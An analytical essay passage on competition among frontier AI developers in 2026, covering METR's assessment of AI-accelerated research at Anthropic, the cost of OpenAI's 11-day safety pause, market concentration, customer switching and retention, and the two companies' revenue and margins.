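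Karthik Tadepalli objects that Anthropic probably didn't speed up the work alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for it. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

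Suppose methods are improving 2.5 times as fast, and research computing is three times what it would otherwise have been. The extra computing contributes a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for faster work, slightly less than half of the total effect on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli's calculation also puts AI's share below 50%.

This objection relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and outsiders can't see what it did. Anthropic planned a check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but dropped it before METR had reached any conclusion. If Tadepalli is right, AI assistance helps most where chips are plentiful, so a Chinese developer with fewer chips would gain less than Anthropic does from an equally good AI research assistant.

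### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR kept control of the conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main question.

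Anthropic told METR that it was redacting confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, since a rival that knew which methods had worked could skip many experiments. It is also convenient for Anthropic, whose public account had been more cautious than its private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Its private central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

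METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### When faster research widens a lead

A leader that does research twice as fast doesn't necessarily pull away, because followers have advantages of their own. The gap in index points grows only if

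*a* × *s* > *b* × *f*

Here *a* is the leader's pace without help from AI, in points a year, and *s* is the factor by which AI speeds it up. The follower's pace working alone is *b*, and *f* is the factor by which following the leader speeds it up, through published methods, distillation and cheaper training. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower working alone would gain 7, following has to double the follower's pace to keep the gap constant. If AI then doubles the leader's pace, following has to quadruple the pace the follower would have alone, unless AI speeds up the follower's own research too.

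At the start of the table, both developers are gaining 14 points a year and the follower is 7 points behind, which is a lag of six months by either measure. The table shows their positions after a year at the new rates, using METR's factors of 1.4 and 1.9 as examples.

| Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up | Points gap | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | 12.6 | 7.7 months | 10.8 months |
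| 1.9 | None | 19.6 | 8.8 months | 16.8 months |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 14.0 | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 3.2 months | 3.2 months |

If the leader and the follower speed up equally, the follower's lag in time almost halves even though the gap in points stays the same.

Followers get some of the benefit too, because they can pay for the leader's public models or use their own. According to scaling01, for example, Kimi K3's skill at optimising code for AI chips saves time and money when testing new ideas. Only an unreleased model gives its maker an advantage that rivals can't buy.

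scaling01's trend lines from July suggest that Anthropic was pulling away. Its ECI was rising by 25 points a year if Mythos Preview counts and by 18.1 if it doesn't, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai, 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. At those rates, Anthropic would gain about 9 to 11 points a year on the two Chinese developers with Mythos Preview included, but only 2 to 4 on public models.

The public results since then don't show a lasting lead. OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 in little more than a week, and Moonshot's lag at release shrank. OpenAI may have sped up as much as Anthropic, or Anthropic's gains may still be in models it hasn't released. Public scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

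### What a pause costs

If leads are this short, stopping for safety might seem to mean losing. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026. At the record's usual pace of 14 points a year, the cost was at most

14 × 11 / 365 ≈ 0.4 points

That is much less than the typical error in an ECI score and about a fifth of the usual gain from one record to the next. It is an upper limit because it assumes no useful work during the halt, when researchers could presumably still analyse results, prepare data and plan. OpenAI's slowdown in August didn't keep it from the top spot either, as Astra took the record from Anthropic a few weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which saw no need to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

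The calculation leaves out several losses. If AI has doubled the pace of research, 11 days of delay lose 0.8 points instead of 0.4. Delaying a model that helps to build its successor also delays the successor, so the loss can compound. Idle chips also cost money. OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget comes to about $1.5 billion for 11 days, so if half of it goes to research and training, stopping that work completely would waste up to $750 million.

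A small delay can determine who holds the record. GPT-6.2 Astra came out no more than eight days after Fable 5.2. If the halt delayed Astra by the full 11 days, then without the halt OpenAI would have released it first.

The rules that follow a pause may slow a developer more than the pause itself. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. However, the calculation does not include the benefit of preventing any accidents that would have happened without a pause.

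A much longer halt could erase a developer's lead. If rivals kept gaining 14 points a year, a developer with a five-point lead, like the one Fable 5.2 had at its release, would lose it in about 130 days, or about 65 if rivals gained twice as fast.

If all the leaders stopped together, none would lose ground to another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has praised a proposal for industry-wide limits, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down. But developers outside such an agreement would gain on everyone in it. At 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would gain about 7 points during a six-month halt, which is roughly the usual distance between open-weight models and the frontier. It would probably gain somewhat less, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader.

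## Whether a better model wins and keeps customers

Losing a few weeks' lead costs a developer money only if customers were paying for that lead. They can do so by paying a higher price, using the model more, or continuing to buy from the same developer out of habit after rivals have caught up.

### How long a model takes to pay for itself

An invented example shows how much depends on what happens after the lead ends. A model costs $1 billion to train. While it is ahead, it brings in an extra $300 million a month in gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Once a rival matches it, the extra profit drops to $60 million a month. If the lead lasts *L* months and ends before the model has paid for itself, then

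payback time in months = *L* + (1,000 − 300*L*) / 60

| Length of lead | Extra profit while ahead | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 16.7 months |
| 1 month | $300 million | 12.7 months |
| 2 months | $600 million | 8.7 months |
| 3 months | $900 million | 4.7 months |
| 3.3 months | $1 billion | 3.3 months |

Each extra month in the lead shortens the payback period by four months. Keeping customers afterwards helps almost as much. If the model leads for two months and then earns $120 million a month instead of $60 million, it pays for itself in 5.3 months instead of 8.7.

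The example optimistically assumes that the $60 million never shrinks. If it halved every 3.2 months, as the price of a fixed capability does, profit after the lead would total only about $277 million. A model would then need to lead for at least 2.4 months to recover its cost, so a two-month lead would be too short. Profit may fall more slowly than price, though, because serving a model also gets cheaper and low prices attract more use.

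### Signs that models are becoming interchangeable

SemiAnalysis describes a common worry among investors that models will become a commodity, with buyers choosing on price because all suppliers' models are about equally good. If open-weight models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, the leading developers' margins would collapse.

One sign is that OpenAI no longer dominates the market as it did in 2023. Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares:

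HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) sums the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten sellers of equal size score 1,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the HHI for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score (10,000 divided by the index) rose from 2.2 to 4.8. The whole change came from OpenAI's decline. Its share fell from 65% to 34%, which alone took about 3,070 points off the index, while the other sellers' combined contribution rose by about 600. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

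The paper calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", using an HHI of 2,500 as the threshold for high concentration. The 2023 US merger guidelines set that threshold at 1,800, and by that standard the market was still highly concentrated. The four largest sellers still had 81% of it. A lower HHI also shows only that customers buy from more sellers, not that the sellers offer the same thing. A town with five equally popular restaurants has an HHI of 2,000 even if no two serve similar food.

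Customers can switch models easily, which is better evidence that the models are interchangeable. The marketplace OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one standard interface, so a programmer can move to another model without rewriting the program. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that customers can also name fallback models, which take over under conditions they choose. Switching still takes work, since a company has to check that the new model does its job properly, but contracts often don't make it harder. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multi-year commitment, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

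Customers are also using far more open-weight models. CodeSOTA (2026) found that Chinese developers' share of the tokens tracked in a year of OpenRouter data rose from 15% to 52% by April 2026. SemiAnalysis reported in August that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

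Those token counts understate the leaders' position. Total tokens in CodeSOTA's data grew 11-fold in the year, so the other developers' volume still grew about 6-fold while their share fell. Tokens from the expensive developers also cost 10 to 30 times as much. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* covers 30 applications that spent about $75 million through OpenRouter in a month. Xiaomi's cheap MiMo-V2-Pro processed the most tokens, about 15% of the total, but Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for the most spending, about a third.

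The difference between use and revenue is just as clear for whole companies. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This is partly because anyone can host an open-weight model without paying its developer. Open-weight models can therefore take a lot of work from closed models without earning their developers much money.

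### Signs that they are not

Customers still pay much more for a new capability when it first appears, as the first reasoning models showed. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, about 19 times the price that *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives for models without reasoning. DeepSeek then released R1 at $0.55, 96% less. The paper concludes that the premium had come from market power, not higher costs. By the second quarter of 2025, the paper's price for reasoning models was back at $10, or 23 times the price of the others, and customers who wanted more ability than R1 offered had to pay a premium again.

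The same paper finds that flagship prices have hardly fallen, with a halving time of 3.6 years compared with 1.1 years for the cheapest models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. Models whose price falls to $5 or less drop out of the category, which limits how far flagship prices can fall.

Anthropic's growth is the strongest evidence that a good product can escape price competition. SemiAnalysis calculates that the company has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since the general release of Claude Code, its programming agent, in May 2025. Other products and a growing market also contributed, but coding agents increase how much one person can spend. An agent reads files, runs tests and corrects its mistakes, and the customer pays for every step.

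According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), business users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. Among those who did, the top 5% spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. ChatGPT Plus subscribers, by contrast, pay a flat $20 a month, so heavier use raises OpenAI's costs but not its revenue.

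Price competition reduced this revenue surprisingly little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 5% of its second-quarter revenue. The price of a fixed capability falls by 47% in an average quarter, and a fall of that size across all of Anthropic's sales would have cost it more than $5 billion. Most of its customers were evidently not looking for the lowest price on last quarter's capability.

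The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's protection. Part of the 47% comes from newer models needing fewer tokens, which would reduce how much customers buy but would not appear in the $600 million. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 only about a week before the quarter ended, so most of the effect of its lower price will appear in the fourth quarter.

Experts also keep choosing a model for reasons that benchmarks miss. SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable 5 after Kimi K3 had beaten it on their own tests. This is one firm's preference, and a firm with a large research budget may care less about price than most. But if the people who ran the tests don't follow the results, other customers are unlikely to switch over a few benchmark points.

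### Whether customers form habits

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use, grouped each model's users by when they started and tracked how many were still using it later. Users came and went quickly overall, but a few early groups stayed with a model even after newer models appeared. The study calls this the "glass slipper" effect, after Cinderella. It occurs when a new model is the first to do a certain job well enough at an acceptable price, and customers who need that job done build their systems around it.

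If this is right, a short lead can win customers who stay long after it ends, but only if the leader's model can do something no earlier model could. A model that does the same jobs slightly better would win few lasting customers. The evidence comes from a marketplace where switching is unusually easy, which makes the loyalty more impressive. However, the study identified the loyal groups after seeing who had stayed, and with many models and starting dates, a few groups might last longer by chance.

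A customer can also switch models but stay with the same developer. Someone who moved from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, for example, kept paying Anthropic. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) therefore tracks accounts for twelve weeks by developer as well as by model. Trying a model is also very different from paying for it. The paper's groups of first-time users include 2.1 million accounts for DeepSeek and only 0.5 million for Anthropic, although Anthropic earns far more.

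Net revenue retention, a measure of customer loyalty, is what a company's customers from a year ago spend now divided by what they spent then. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. The actual figure was about 900%, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's total revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter, so most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers buying more.

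But the 900% figure measures only how customers' spending on Claude changed. A company that spent $1 million on Claude last year and $9 million this year has 900% retention, even if it now spends $20 million on GPT. Sacra notes that companies often use both developers' models and shift work between them as new releases come out. While AI use is growing this fast, a developer can lose a large part of a customer's work and still report high retention.

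### Revenue and margins at the end of 2026

Anthropic went public in November, so its detailed accounts are now available. The table uses figures from its amended filing, as reported by Nolan and Sacra. The first-quarter operating result and the computing costs for the first two quarters are calculated from the other figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
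|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | – | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost $5 billion. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

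These accounts don't show how profitable it is to serve customers, because the computing costs also include research and training, and Anthropic hasn't published the split. If half of the computing in the third quarter went to customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, the gross margin would be about 71% before other costs of serving them. If three-quarters did, it would be about 56%. Either margin would be far above what a seller of an interchangeable product normally earns.

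OpenAI's results are weaker and less certain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's was only about $10 billion.

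Annualised revenue takes sales over a short period and extends them to a full year, so the choice of period matters. OpenAI's claim of $3 billion in annualised advertising revenue was based on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest days for online shopping in the US. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates annualised revenue.

The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, OpenAI records only its own share of about 20 cents, while Anthropic records the whole dollar. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If that proportion held in the third quarter and Anthropic had counted only 20 cents of each dollar from those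 sales, its revenue would have been about $10 billion, roughly the same as OpenAI's. This is an extreme case, because Anthropic may well keep a larger share.

Even after such an adjustment, the market looks at least as concentrated by revenue as the HHI of 2,086 suggests. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. If all other developers together earned another $50 billion, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would contribute almost 2,800 points to the index, or about 2,200 with Anthropic's revenue reduced by 40% for cloud sales. On these assumptions, most of the share OpenAI has lost since 2023 has gone to Anthropic.

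Both companies depend on customers who could leave much faster than the companies could cut their costs. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted to buy another $13.8 billion of services, less than three months' revenue. Anthropic had committed to spending $69.8 billion over the next 12 months and about $895 billion in total, mostly on computing. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

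Anthropic attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, to customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this revenue came from distillation, which may be helping to end Anthropic's lead.

### How fast customers move after a release

The autumn's releases show that customers can switch models within weeks and that they don't choose a model by score alone. 虎嗅网 reports each model's share of estimated spending on OpenRouter, using data from the tracking site 06.ai.

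| Model | Time since release | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 days | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fourth week | 33.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 days | 5.9% |

GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's tests but cost 40% as much per task. Nineteen days later, Anthropic responded with Opus 5.5, which took a larger share of spending than Astra ever had. Astra's advantage in value for money was therefore much shorter than its lead in capability, since it held the ECI record for about two months. In the payback example, shortening the lead from two months to 19 days would lengthen the payback time from 8.7 months to about 14.

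GPT-6.2 Astra also matched the best models on the ECI, but early testers complained about working with it, and one called it nearly unusable for really complex tasks. On Artificial Analysis's tests of coding agents, it did no better than GPT-6 Astra and worse than Fable 5.2. It also faced stronger competition than its predecessor had, including several new Gemini models. According to Forlini, Google's Gemini 4 Neon has been gaining share on OpenRouter since November.

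Revenue has not followed the record either. The table compares the holder of the ECI record with each company's growth.

| Period | Record-holder | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | Anthropic, then OpenAI from early September | Revenue up 47% on the previous quarter | Revenue up about 50% on the previous quarter |
| October | OpenAI | Annualised revenue up from $71 billion to $81 billion | Annualised revenue flat at about $50 billion |

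Anthropic held the record for most of the third quarter, but OpenAI grew at least as fast. In October their positions reversed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth that summer to how useful its models were in practice compared with its rivals'. Customers disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Fable's rules on keeping users' data deterred some of them. Opus 5.5 then gave them a good, affordable model. Two periods are too few to establish a pattern, and large companies may take months to act on a release. But the figures fit the view that customers respond to how useful a model is for its price, which the record doesn't measure.

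OpenRouter's data probably overstates how quickly customers switch across the whole market, because those who expect to switch have the most reason to use it. OpenRouter is also small. CodeSOTA's 30 applications spent $75 million in a month on all developers' models, which was only about 2% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue at the time.

Elsewhere, however, usage appears to shift quickly. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many in January 2026. Many of the users Codex gained may have been new to coding agents, or may have used both. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to Axios, citing data from the payments company Ramp.

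Some customers switch for reasons unrelated to quality or price. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A company like Spellbook can replace the model inside its software without changing how its own customers work, so their habits protect it rather than the model's developer. The makers of Cursor, a popular programming tool, went further and built their own model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. OpenAI had decided to stop supplying Cursor, which now belongs to Elon Musk and is called Grok Build. On 2 December, after two months without revenue growth, OpenAI reversed that decision and offered the tool its whole GPT-6 series.
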